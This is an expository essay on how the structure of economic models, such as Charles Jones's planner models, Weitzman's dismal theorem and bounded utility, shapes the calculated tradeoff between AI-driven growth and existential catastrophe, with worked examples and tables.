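# How the structure of economic models decides the tradeoff between AI growth and catastrophic risk

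## Weighing AI's growth against catastrophe in an economic model

Economists who study advanced AI have begun to model the trade-off between faster growth and the risk of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. AI may make economies grow several times faster than they do now, but it may also cause such a catastrophe. Economists can put both possibilities into one model and calculate how likely catastrophe would have to be before the growth stopped being worth it.

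In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation to limit how fast AI may improve itself and to pace the most capable models, although his company, Anthropic, builds such models. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), published at the end of that month, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may outstrip people and asked that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

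*The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, reduces the tradeoff between growth and catastrophic risk to a few lines of algebra and is a good place to learn how these models work. A pocket calculator is enough to follow nearly everything in this section.

### The planner's sum

The decision-maker in these models is a planner, an imagined person who tries to maximize everyone's total expected welfare. No government behaves like this, but imagining a planner lets economists ask which choice would be best if everyone's welfare counted and rivalry between companies or countries did not interfere. "Expected" means that the planner weights each outcome by its probability, so a policy with a 90% chance of 100 units of welfare and a 10% chance of nothing has an expected welfare of 90 units.

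Welfare starts with consumption, the goods and services a person uses in a year. A utility function is the rule that turns a level of consumption into a level of wellbeing. Jones uses the one that macroeconomists reach for most often:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption, measured so that today's average is 1, and log is the natural logarithm. If γ is 1 and the constant ū is 6, today's consumption gives a utility of 6, and doubling it gives 6.69.

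The curvature parameter γ (gamma) measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people grow richer. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them as before if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, and the constant ū determines how far above zero the utility of an ordinary life is. Without ū, the formula with γ = 2 would make every life worse than death.

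The planner also has to add up welfare over time, using a discount rate that gives less weight to welfare further in the future. At a rate of 1% a year, welfare seventy years away counts for about half as much as welfare today. In Jones's model, births and deaths also affect the sum because they change the number of people whose welfare counts. He subtracts the birth rate from the discount rate, which leaves a net rate of 1%, and then adds a mortality rate of 1%. The weight on each person alive at the start therefore falls by 2% a year, so a constant yearly utility that lasts forever is worth 50 times its yearly value (1/0.02).

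The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that catastrophe strikes, given that it has not yet struck. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate summed over time, and the chance of survival is e raised to minus that sum. A hazard rate of 1% a year for 40 years gives a cumulative risk of 0.40 and a survival chance of 67%, so the probability of catastrophe is about 33%. This is less than 40% because catastrophe can strike in a given year only if it has not struck before. When timing matters little, an economist can put all the risk at a single moment, as Jones does in the model that yields the break-even formula below. In that model, when the planner adopts AI, either everyone dies that day, with some probability, or the risk is over.

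### What a year of life is worth

To weigh growth against catastrophe, the planner needs an exchange rate between dollars and deaths. Economists estimate it from the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs and the money people spend on safety. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is a price for small changes in risk, not the amount a particular person would accept to die.

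Jones spreads the $10 million over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old American might still live, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000. He puts yearly consumption per person at around $40,000. The ratio is a little over 6, and he rounds it to 6: a year of life is worth six years of consumption. In symbols the value of a life-year is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

where u′(c) is the benefit of one more unit of consumption. The top of the fraction is everything a person loses when they lose a year. Dividing by u′(c) turns that loss into dollars, and dividing by c turns the dollars into years of consumption.

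A year of life can be worth more than all the consumption in it because the conversion to dollars uses the value of the last dollar a person spends. That dollar buys something fairly trivial, while the first few thousand buy food and shelter. If every dollar brought the same benefit, and life had no value apart from what those dollars bought, v would be exactly 1.

Nobody can observe ū, but an economist can calibrate it by choosing the value that makes the model reproduce the observed figure of 6. When γ = 1, the formula for v reduces to ū + log c. At c = 1, log c is zero, so ū must be 6. When γ = 2, the same figure requires ū to be 7.

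A later paper, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps the $10 million value of life but uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000, which lowers the value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption to about 4.5. But the official US value of life has also risen, to $13.2 million for 2023 according to the Department of Transportation, which gives 5.9 with the newer consumption figure. So 6 still looks fair for the United States, with about 4.5 as a reasonable low case. In the models with γ of 1 or more, the value is lower still for poorer people, who have more to gain from an extra dollar.

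A deeper doubt is whether economists can use the price people put on small risks to their own lives to value human extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, pointed out that this method assumes the cost of losing all human life equals the sum of the costs of losing each life. She tested the assumption against American spending on asteroid defence. On her rough figures, about $3 billion cut the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000, which implies that the country valued each life at around $0.75 million. The benchmark in Jones's 2025 paper, adjusted for a death ten years from now, is $7.5 million.

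Chevalier suggests that people may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths in it, or that the public has trouble judging very small probabilities. I find the second explanation easier to believe because, in a survey she cites, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority.

The sum-of-lives assumption therefore remains unproven, and because it concerns the model's form, a better estimate of the value of life could not fix it.

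### The break-even risk

Call total welfare without AI W₀, and total welfare with AI, if all goes well, W₁. Adopting AI brings a one-time probability p that everybody dies, and death has a utility of zero. The expected welfare from adopting is then (1 − p) × W₁. The planner should adopt as long as this exceeds W₀, and the two are equal when

p* = 1 − W₀ / W₁

The break-even risk, p*, is the highest probability of catastrophe at which AI is still worth the risk in a given model. If welfare without AI is 90 and welfare with it is 100, the break-even risk is 10%.

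The formula gives a break-even risk, so the economist doesn't have to estimate how dangerous AI is. In a simpler model, Jones needed an annual probability of extinction, and he described the values he tried as "completely made up". Readers can instead compare their own estimate with the break-even risk.

In a simple case, AI doubles everyone's consumption overnight, γ is 1, and there is no other growth with or without AI. Annual utility is 6 without AI and 6.69 with it. Each stream is worth 50 times its annual utility, so W₀ is 300 and W₁ is about 334.7. The break-even risk is 1 − 300/334.7, or 10.4%.

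Ordinary growth lowers the break-even risk slightly, to 9.0%. If consumption grows by 2% a year, logarithmic utility rises by 0.02 each year. At a total discount rate of 2%, these increases add 0.02/0.02², or 50 units, to welfare both with and without AI, bringing the totals to 384.7 and 350. But if the AI economy doubled once and then stopped growing while the ordinary economy kept growing, welfare would be 334.7 with AI and 350 without, and the planner should reject AI even if it carried no risk.

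The value of a life-year also strongly affects the break-even risk. A higher value means a larger constant ū, which adds the same amount to W₀ and W₁. The gain from AI then becomes a smaller share of what the planner stands to lose, so the break-even risk falls. With a life-year worth 4.5 instead of 6, and ordinary growth in both worlds, the break-even risk in the example rises from 9.0% to 11.2%. Population size has no effect because it multiplies W₀ and W₁ by the same number.

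A serious objection to this set-up is that it treats the chance of disaster as fixed. Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice, arguing that the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. Jones concedes much of this. He notes that investment in safety may lower the risk, that it may be best to delay AI until it does, and that calculations like his apply once the risk will fall no further.

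The gain from waiting can be large, even when the risk is below the break-even threshold. Suppose the risk today is 8%, just under the 9.0% threshold, and a year's delay would halve it (both numbers are invented). Expected welfare is about 354 if we go ahead now, 350 if we never do, and 369 if we wait a year and then go ahead. A risk below break-even is therefore a reason to prefer AI now to no AI ever, but it doesn't settle whether AI later would be better still.

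### Common inputs and structural choices

Unless stated otherwise, the worked examples from here on use one set of inputs, taken from Jones's illustrative calibration.

| Input | Value | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a life-year | 6 times annual consumption | About $250,000 against $40,000 |
| Growth without AI | 2% a year | Consumption doubles in about 35 years |
| Growth with AI | 10% a year | Consumption doubles in about 7 years |
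| Mortality | 1% a year | A life expectancy of 100 years |
| Net discount rate | 1% a year | A total discount of 2% once mortality is added |

Some of these numbers are better grounded than others. Growth of 2% matches the United States' record over the past 150 years. The 10% is a guess that Jones made deliberately generous to AI. He calculates that reaching it in a standard growth model would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. The life expectancy of 100 is a round number, higher than in any country today. Jones does not offer these numbers as a forecast, and he says the answer depends on quantities nobody can measure precisely.

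All five are parameters, meaning numbers fed into a model. A structural assumption is a choice about the model's form, such as which events can happen in it or how it computes welfare. Lowering the value of a life-year from 6 to 4.5 changes a parameter, whereas replacing Chevalier's sum of individual deaths with another measure of extinction would change the structure. Curvature is partly both, since γ is a number but its value also determines whether utility has an upper limit.

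Five structural choices recur in this literature:

- Utility may keep rising for as long as consumption does, or it may be bounded, with a ceiling that it cannot exceed however rich people become.
- The catastrophe may be extinction, or a partial catastrophe that leaves survivors with lower consumption or in smaller numbers.
- Risk may build up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology (state risk), or it may come with each advance (transition risk, which some authors call step risk).
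- The planner may look a few decades ahead or into the indefinite future, and may or may not count people who have not been born.
- Welfare in different years and different lives may be added together, as in the examples above, or the planner may combine it by another rule, such as multiplication.

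## Whether a model's form matters more than its numbers

More than a decade before Jones wrote about AI, economists studying climate change argued over how much modeling choices like these five matter. Martin Weitzman of Harvard claimed that the form of a model could determine its answer almost regardless of the numbers. William Nordhaus of Yale and Robert Pindyck of MIT replied that his result rested on an implausible assumption about extreme poverty. Pindyck later argued that the large climate models were too arbitrary to guide policy.

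### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) uses a model with two dates, today and roughly two centuries from now, and sets today's consumption to 1. Future consumption is uncertain, and severe warming could push it arbitrarily close to zero. The utility function has the same curvature parameter as Jones's but at first lacks the constant ū. With γ = 2, utility is −1/c, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Marginal utility, the benefit per unit of a small increase in consumption, is 1/c² and rises without limit. At a hundredth of today's consumption, a small increase is worth 10,000 times as much as the same increase today.

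Weitzman asked how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one more unit at a later date. Apart from ordinary discounting, the answer is expected marginal utility, which is the average of marginal utility across possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

1. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, and economists know how wide it is. Disasters then become improbable faster than marginal utility grows, so expected marginal utility is finite.
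2. In practice nobody knows the width. Economists have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and the true curve may be wider than their estimate.
3. Averaging over all the widths that the evidence leaves open turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. This looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.
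4. Let y be the size of a disaster, measured as the fall in the logarithm of consumption. Marginal utility grows exponentially with y, while the probability shrinks only as a power of y. The exponential always overtakes the power in the end, so expected marginal utility is infinite.

For example, suppose γ is 2, so marginal utility grows like e^(2y), and the probability shrinks like 1/y^10. Their product is about 0.05 when y is 10 but about 23,000 when y is 20, and it keeps climbing. More data would raise the power above 10 and delay the point at which the exponential overtakes it, but no finite amount of data could prevent that.

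Weitzman put a floor under consumption, below which people die and marginal utility stops rising, because an infinite expected marginal utility would imply that society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce warming slightly. The floor depends on a parameter, λ (lambda), which is like the value of a statistical life but for a whole civilization. With γ = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 100 times yearly consumption, roughly in line with ordinary estimates for one person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if λ is 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. In its exact form, the dismal theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ does, however much data economists have.

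With λ = 1,000, Weitzman's utility function becomes 1,001 − 1/c, which is Jones's function with a far larger ū. Today's utility is 1,000 and the utility of death is zero, so a 0.5% chance of the end of civilization lowers expected utility to 995. Cutting consumption by 83% would lower utility by the same amount, so people should give up at most 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. With λ = 100, the most they should give up is 33%. The floor on utility makes the answer finite instead of infinite, but the answer still depends heavily on λ, which Weitzman thought economists could hope to know only to within about a factor of ten.

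He thought the main lesson was that economists can always remove the infinity by adding a bound, but the result then depends on a bound they don't understand. He suggested that the debate over discount rates, which had dominated climate economics, might matter less than the debate over how bad the worst outcomes could be. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so dangers whose worst cases might be comparable, though he thought climate change was the most worrying.

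### Where the infinity comes from

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) uses an asteroid to show what unlimited marginal utility implies. With γ above 1 and no floor, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the probability of impact, even at 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

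He also showed that fat tails alone do not make expected marginal utility infinite. Suppose the probability density of future consumption shrinks like c^k as c approaches zero. Multiplying it by marginal utility, c^(−γ), gives c^(k−γ), so expected marginal utility is finite as long as γ is less than k + 1. If k is 2, for example, it is finite with γ = 2 and infinite with γ = 3. The theorem therefore requires a very fat tail, very high curvature or some of both.

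Nordhaus estimated how fat the tail is from the worst ten-year declines in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He took 3 as a representative estimate of the tail's exponent and concluded that the infinity would require a curvature of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. That threshold looks too high by one, because his exponent describes the probability of a fall at least as deep as a given level. A probability that shrinks like c^3 has a density that shrinks like c^2, so a curvature of 3 would be enough. His estimates of the exponent from the deepest collapses alone are lower, at about 2.4, although the most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

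The data therefore do not rule out Weitzman's result as firmly as Nordhaus suggests. A more basic problem is that they cover national collapses, which the rest of the world survived, so they cannot show how likely a worldwide collapse is. Nordhaus also argued from ice cores that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by much more than 12°C, which would cut off the tail of the temperature distribution. Weitzman had already answered that a limit on temperature does not limit the damage, because nobody knows what very high temperatures would do.

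Nordhaus's point about policy is harder to answer. Weitzman's theorem concerns the size of the expected loss, but a planner needs to know how much each available action would reduce it. If no defence could stop the very largest asteroids, they would add the same loss to every option, so the planner could ignore them when choosing.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that the tails might be fat and changed the utility function instead. In his simple model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. With γ = 2 and no cap on marginal utility, expected marginal utility is 13 times its normal value with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one. He then capped marginal utility once consumption fell far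 enough, which has the same effect as Weitzman's floor.

Pindyck's formulas give these values of expected marginal utility:

| Fall in consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No cap | 13.0 | Infinite |

Any cap makes the fat-tailed answer finite. If the cap takes effect early enough, a thin tail justifies more spending on prevention than a fat one, because the thin tail puts more probability on moderately bad outcomes. Pindyck concluded that whether a tail is fat or thin does not by itself determine what to do.

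But the table also supports Weitzman. Moving the cap from a 99% loss to a 99.9% loss multiplies the fat-tailed answer by nearly five, and economists could not determine from any data which cap is right. (In Pindyck's formula these losses would take 99 and 999 degrees of warming, so the lower rows illustrate the mathematics rather than realistic climate outcomes.) Both replies appeared in a journal symposium, where Weitzman (2011) described himself as "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to their particular formal version. He seems right to have retreated to this position, because the infinity is a product of the formula, but the answer is still sensitive to unknown extremes without it.

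### Pindyck's case against elaborate models

Governments estimate the damage from carbon emissions with integrated assessment models, which link emissions to temperature and temperature to the economy. In *Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2013) called these models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis".

Pindyck's main target in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015) was the damage function, the equation that converts warming into lost output. In Nordhaus's model the loss depends on the square of the warming, and Pindyck objected that no theory or data favour the square over the cube. The difference is small for the warming that economists have studied and large beyond it. If one function uses only the square and another only the cube, and both are set to give a 3% loss at 3°C, they give losses of 26% and 53% respectively at 10°C.

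Some modellers deal with this uncertainty by drawing each parameter at random from a probability distribution and running the model thousands of times. Pindyck replied that nobody knows the right distributions either. He had tried three plausible distributions for warming, all with the same mean and variance, and they gave very different estimates of how much society should pay to avoid warming.

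Pindyck's strongest evidence on this question, however, suggests that numbers matter more than form. Nordhaus put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $11, while Nicholas Stern's 2007 review for the British government implied more than $200. They used different models, but Pindyck attributed almost the whole gap to the discount rate. Anyone who settled on a discount rate, he wrote, would hardly need a model. This is a fair point about those two models, but he also thought that neither could account for a catastrophe, which he considered the most important feature. Comparing them therefore cannot show how adding a catastrophe would change the results.

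Pindyck proposed replacing these models with a short calculation whose assumptions are all easy to see. Experts would agree on a few catastrophic outcomes and their probabilities, such as a 20% chance that output falls by 10% in fifty years, a 10% chance that it falls by 30% and a 5% chance that it falls by 50%. The expected loss in this example is 7.5% of output. Economists would then discount the loss and divide it by the emission cuts needed to avoid it. The discount rate still matters a great deal, since a 7.5% loss in fifty years counts as 4.6% today at a 1% rate and 0.7% at a 5% rate.

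Pindyck accepted small models as a way to organize thought but objected to treating their output as a forecast. Jones uses his own models in the way Pindyck accepted, to study how the answer changes with the setup of the problem.

### Choosing how long to run AI

In Jones's first model, society chooses T, the number of years for which it runs an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g, which he sets at 10%, and carries a hazard rate δ (delta). After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times today's level and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors enjoy the new level of consumption forever. Expected welfare is

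e^(−δT) × u(c) × N/ρ, where c = e^(gT)

Here N is the population and ρ (rho) is the discount rate, and neither affects the best choice of T.

Running the AI a little longer has a cost and a benefit. It reduces the chance of survival at the rate δ, which costs δ × u(c). It also raises consumption at the rate g, which adds g × c × u′(c). The planner should continue until the two are equal:

δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

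Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) leaves the value of a life-year on the left:

v(c) = g/δ

If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. When γ is 1 or more, this value, v, rises as people get richer, so after enough growth, further risk is no longer worth taking.

How much consumption must grow before v reaches 10 depends on the curvature, γ. With γ = 1, v is 6 + log c, so log c has to rise by 4 and consumption has to rise 55-fold. Output per person in the United States has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% growth, a 55-fold rise takes 40 years, and the cumulative probability of extinction over that time reaches 33%. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. The AI runs for 4.5 years, and the risk is 4%.

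If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than 5, so the planner should not run the AI at all.

Jones tabulated the results for curvatures of 1, 2 and 3. The rows for 0.9 and 1.5 below come from applying his rule to those values.

| γ | Years of AI use, δ = 1% | Final consumption (today = 1) | Probability of extinction | Years of AI use, δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
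| 0.9 | No stopping point | Unlimited | Approaches 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 8% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

The last column is the same in every row because Jones calibrates every version of the model to the same value of a life-year today. Whatever the curvature, the planner should start only if δ is below 10%/6, or 1.67%. Whether to run the AI at all therefore depends on the hazard rate, and deciding that requires better numbers. The curvature determines how far to go after that, so someone who has already decided to begin needs to know more about the shape of utility.

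The value of a life-year matters for both questions. With the lower figure of 4.5, the planner should start using AI at any hazard rate below 2.2%. At δ = 2% and γ = 1, the lower figure changes the answer from no use to five years of use, with a risk of about 10%.

The different versions agree only at today's average American consumption, so curvature affects the decision to start for people who consume more or less than that. At half the average, the highest acceptable hazard rate is 1.9% with γ = 1 and 4% with γ = 2. At twice the average, the rates are 1.5% and 0.8%. Higher curvature therefore makes richer people less willing to accept the risk and poorer people more willing. Jones also concludes that people with different incomes will feel very differently about using AI.

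### When a number changes the form

Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the best length of use by a factor of nine, but γ is still a number, and values in between give intermediate answers. Economists can turn almost any structural choice into a parameter like this. Weitzman's floor under consumption is a number that may be zero. Choosing between a square and a cube in a damage function means choosing an exponent of 2 or 3. Even the choice between extinction and partial catastrophe could become a parameter, the share of welfare that the disaster destroys.

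A better sign of a structural choice is that the answer changes in kind when the parameter crosses some threshold. A switch from yes to no isn't enough, since any decision switches somewhere. In Jones's model, the planner stops using AI altogether when δ reaches 1.67%, but the best length of use shrinks gradually as δ approaches that point, and is about seven months at 1.65%. The planner weighs the same cost against the same benefit on both sides of the threshold, so this switch is not a change in kind.

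A model's answer changes in kind when something that limited it no longer does. If consumption has no floor, no probability of disaster is small enough to ignore, but with any floor, small probabilities justify only small sacrifices. Jones's model has a similar threshold at γ = 0.9, where γ is the curvature of utility, when the hazard rate δ is 1% a year. At that curvature, 10% consumption growth eventually raises utility by about 1% a year, just enough to offset the hazard. At 0.9 or below, the planner never has a reason to stop using AI, and extinction becomes certain in the long run. Above 0.9, the planner always stops at some point. In Jones's second model, where AI can bring infinite consumption at once, the threshold is γ = 1.

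Crossing a threshold may matter less in practice than in the algebra. A floor at a millionth of today's consumption gives a finite answer, but it is so large that it would be no more useful to a government than an infinite one. So it helps to check the answers near a threshold as well as those on either side of it.

### Comparing forms fairly

To isolate the effect of a model's form, one has to change the form while holding fixed every fact the model must match. Jones's table does this. When he moves γ from 1 to 2, he also moves ū from 6 to 7, which keeps the value of a life-year at six. If he had left ū at 6, a year of life would have been worth only five, and the best length of use at δ = 1% would have been 6.1 years instead of 4.5. The extra 1.6 years would have come from the lower value of life, not from the shape of the utility function.

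The comparison depends on which facts the economist holds fixed. Pindyck's two distributions gave the same chance of at least 4.5°C of warming, but expected warming was 2°C with the thin tail and 3°C with the fat one. When he set expected warming at 3°C in both, the thin tail justified more prevention over a wider range of caps, extending to a fall in consumption of about 96% instead of about 91%.

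A comparison of the AI models should hold fixed the common inputs taken from Jones's calibration. Some forms also need a number that is not among these inputs, such as how much a partial catastrophe would destroy. Using a single value for that number could make the form look more or less important than it is, so the comparison should cover a range of values.

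## Whether utility has an upper limit

Jones's utility function has an upper limit only for some values of γ, and an economist can switch between the versions with and without a limit without changing the value of a year of life today. This makes the limit a good place to begin comparing forms of the utility function.

In the formula u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), the second term is negative if γ is greater than 1, and it shrinks towards zero as consumption rises. Utility therefore approaches but never reaches ū, which also sets the value of life. Utility has no upper limit if γ is below 1, or with log utility, where each doubling of consumption adds 0.69 however rich people already are.

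If a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, ū is 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. All three versions give the same utility at today's average consumption and the same gain from a small increase in consumption.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.49995 |
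| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

### One gamble on faster growth

Jones's second model, the one-time gamble behind the break-even formula, shows how these differences affect the tradeoff. If humanity survives the adoption of AI, consumption grows by 10% a year forever instead of 2%. In a more extreme version, AI brings a singularity, meaning here that consumption becomes infinite on the day of adoption.

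With γ = 2, staying at the utility ceiling of 7 forever is worth 350 at a total discount rate of 2%. Without AI, people spend many years below the ceiling, so welfare is 325, a shortfall of 25. Growth of 10% cuts the shortfall to 8.3 and raises welfare to 341.7, so the break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. A singularity removes the shortfall but raises the break-even risk only to 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

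Jones calculated the break-even risk for γ of 1.01, 2 and 3. The other rows below come from applying his formulas to the same inputs.

| γ | Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached today | Break-even risk, 10% growth | Break-even risk, singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 36% | 100% |
| 1.01 | 106 | 6% | 35% | 93% |
| 1.1 | 16 | 38% | 26% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 75% | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 7 | 86% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
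| 3 | 6.5 | 92% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and any chance of infinite utility outweighs a finite loss. The planner should then accept every risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls this result "unappealing" and notes that much of economics uses γ above 1.

In an interview with Stanford GSB Insights (2024), he said that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity" because it would make everyone as rich as Bill Gates. That is roughly right if γ is 2, since 10% growth delivers two thirds of the welfare gain of a singularity. If γ is 1.01, it delivers only about 4%.

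### How far away the ceiling is

The singularity column follows from a short formula. Write r for the total discount rate of 2% and g for ordinary growth of 2%.

1. At today's consumption, utility falls short of the ceiling by 1/(γ−1), which is 1 when γ is 2.
2. Ordinary growth shrinks this shortfall by (γ−1)g a year. The discounted sum of all future shortfalls without AI is therefore 1/(γ−1) divided by r + (γ−1)g.
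3. A singularity removes every future shortfall and leaves people at the ceiling, which is worth ū/r in total.
4. The break-even risk is the sum in step 2 as a share of the total in step 3.

Since ū equals v + 1/(γ−1), where v is today's value of a life-year, the share simplifies to

p* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × r/(r + (γ−1)g)

The left-hand fraction is the share of the ceiling that people have not yet reached. The right-hand fraction allows for ordinary growth, which would have closed part of the gap anyway. With γ = 2 and v = 6, the fractions are 1/7 and 1/2, so the break-even risk is their product, 1/14, or 7.1%. With γ = 3 and the same v, they are 1/13 and 1/3, which gives 2.6%.

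The formula also explains the row for γ = 1.01, where the planner would accept a 93% chance of extinction for a singularity even though utility is bounded. Utility is 6 today and its ceiling is 106, so nearly all of the possible gain is still ahead. Consumption would have to rise by a factor of about 10^27 for utility to reach even half the ceiling. At 10% growth that would take 635 years, and welfare that far in the future is discounted to almost nothing.

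How close people already are to the ceiling on utility matters more than whether one exists. Raising γ from 1 to 1.01 creates a ceiling but lowers the break-even risk for a singularity by only seven percentage points, while raising it from 1.1 to 1.5, when a ceiling already exists, lowers that risk by forty points. With a lower value of life (v = 4.5 instead of 6), the break-even risk at γ = 2 rises only from 7.1% to 9.1%.

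### Why a planner might want a ceiling

A planner is offered a coin flip that permanently multiplies everyone's consumption on heads and ends humanity on tails, and there is no other growth. With log utility, the planner should take the bet if heads brings more than 403 times today's consumption, because half of (6 + log 403) equals today's utility of 6. Even at a 99% chance of extinction, the planner should accept if the prize is more than about 10^258 times today's consumption. With γ = 2, no prize justifies an extinction risk above 1/7.

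Most people would probably refuse the coin flip, but refusal alone is weak evidence that utility has an upper limit. Someone might refuse because they think extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, a view unrelated to how much pleasure money can buy.

A better argument comes from a puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and receives $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, although the player has a three-in-four chance of getting $4 or less. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that people should count utility instead of money, and that utility is the logarithm of wealth, which makes the game worth a modest sum.

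Karl Menger showed in 1934 that the puzzle returns if the prizes grow fast enough. In Jones's units, suppose the game multiplies consumption by 7.4 if heads comes on the first flip, by 55 on the second and by 2,981 on the third, so that the logarithm of the prize doubles each time. Each possible outcome adds 1 to expected utility, so the total is again infinite. A planner with log utility should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty for a chance to play, even though every prize is finite. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational person's utility must be bounded.

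Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson argued that even a player who doubts that anyone could offer such a game only needs to think there is some chance that the offer is genuine, because any positive probability of an infinite gain has infinite expected value. Similarly, if γ is 1 or less, a one-in-a-billion chance that AI leads to a singularity is enough to make the break-even risk 100%.

If utility has no upper limit, W₀ and W₁ are both infinite, because a world that rejects AI today also has some tiny chance of reaching a singularity later. Their ratio is therefore undefined, and a planner who takes remote possibilities seriously cannot use it to decide.

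Some economists have also argued for the ceiling from the axioms of expected utility theory, the basic rules of consistent choice. The continuity axiom requires that if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C were infinitely valuable, no such gamble would exist, since even a tiny chance of C would be better than B. The axiom rules out infinitely valuable prizes and gambles, but it does not directly rule out an endless series of better and better finite prizes. The ceiling follows only if the axiom also covers gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, such as Menger's, and someone who rejects the ceiling can deny that it does.

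### What a ceiling costs

The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that bounded value creates its own problems. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years, with the probability cut by another 0.1%, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

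Anyone who ranks gambles consistently must either accept every trade in the series or refuse at least one. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting every trade reckless and refusing one timid. Someone who maximizes expected value is timid if value has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't. Beckstead and Thomas find both attitudes implausible for many kinds of goods.

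Jones's planner with γ = 2 is timid in this sense. Once consumption is a hundred times today's, utility is 6.99 out of a maximum of 7, and the planner should refuse infinite consumption for everyone if it comes with a 0.2% risk of extinction. That may be sensible for consumption, since it is hard to say what anyone would do with more.

Another of their objections, to a ceiling on the total value in the universe, does not apply to Jones. Under such a ceiling, how much good a person can do here depends on how well things went in remote galaxies long ago, because a universe already near its ceiling has little room for improvement. Jones caps each person's utility in each year and adds up people without limit, so what happens in another galaxy does not affect the planner's choice.

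Even if each person's utility has an upper limit, total utility may not. Beckstead and Thomas point out that total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, places no bound on the value of creating good lives. Population size drops out of the break-even formula only when it is the same with and without AI. If AI brought a singularity and also immediately doubled the population, W₁ would be 700 instead of 350, and the break-even risk at γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to 54%.

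In Jones's first model, where society chooses how many years to run AI, population growth offsets the hazard rate one for one. If each year of use raised the population by 0.5% and carried a 1% risk of extinction, society should behave as if the risk were 0.5%. With γ = 2, the best length of use would rise from 4.5 years to 11, and the total risk of extinction from 4% to 10%. If AI raised the population by 1% a year or more, society would never have a reason to stop.

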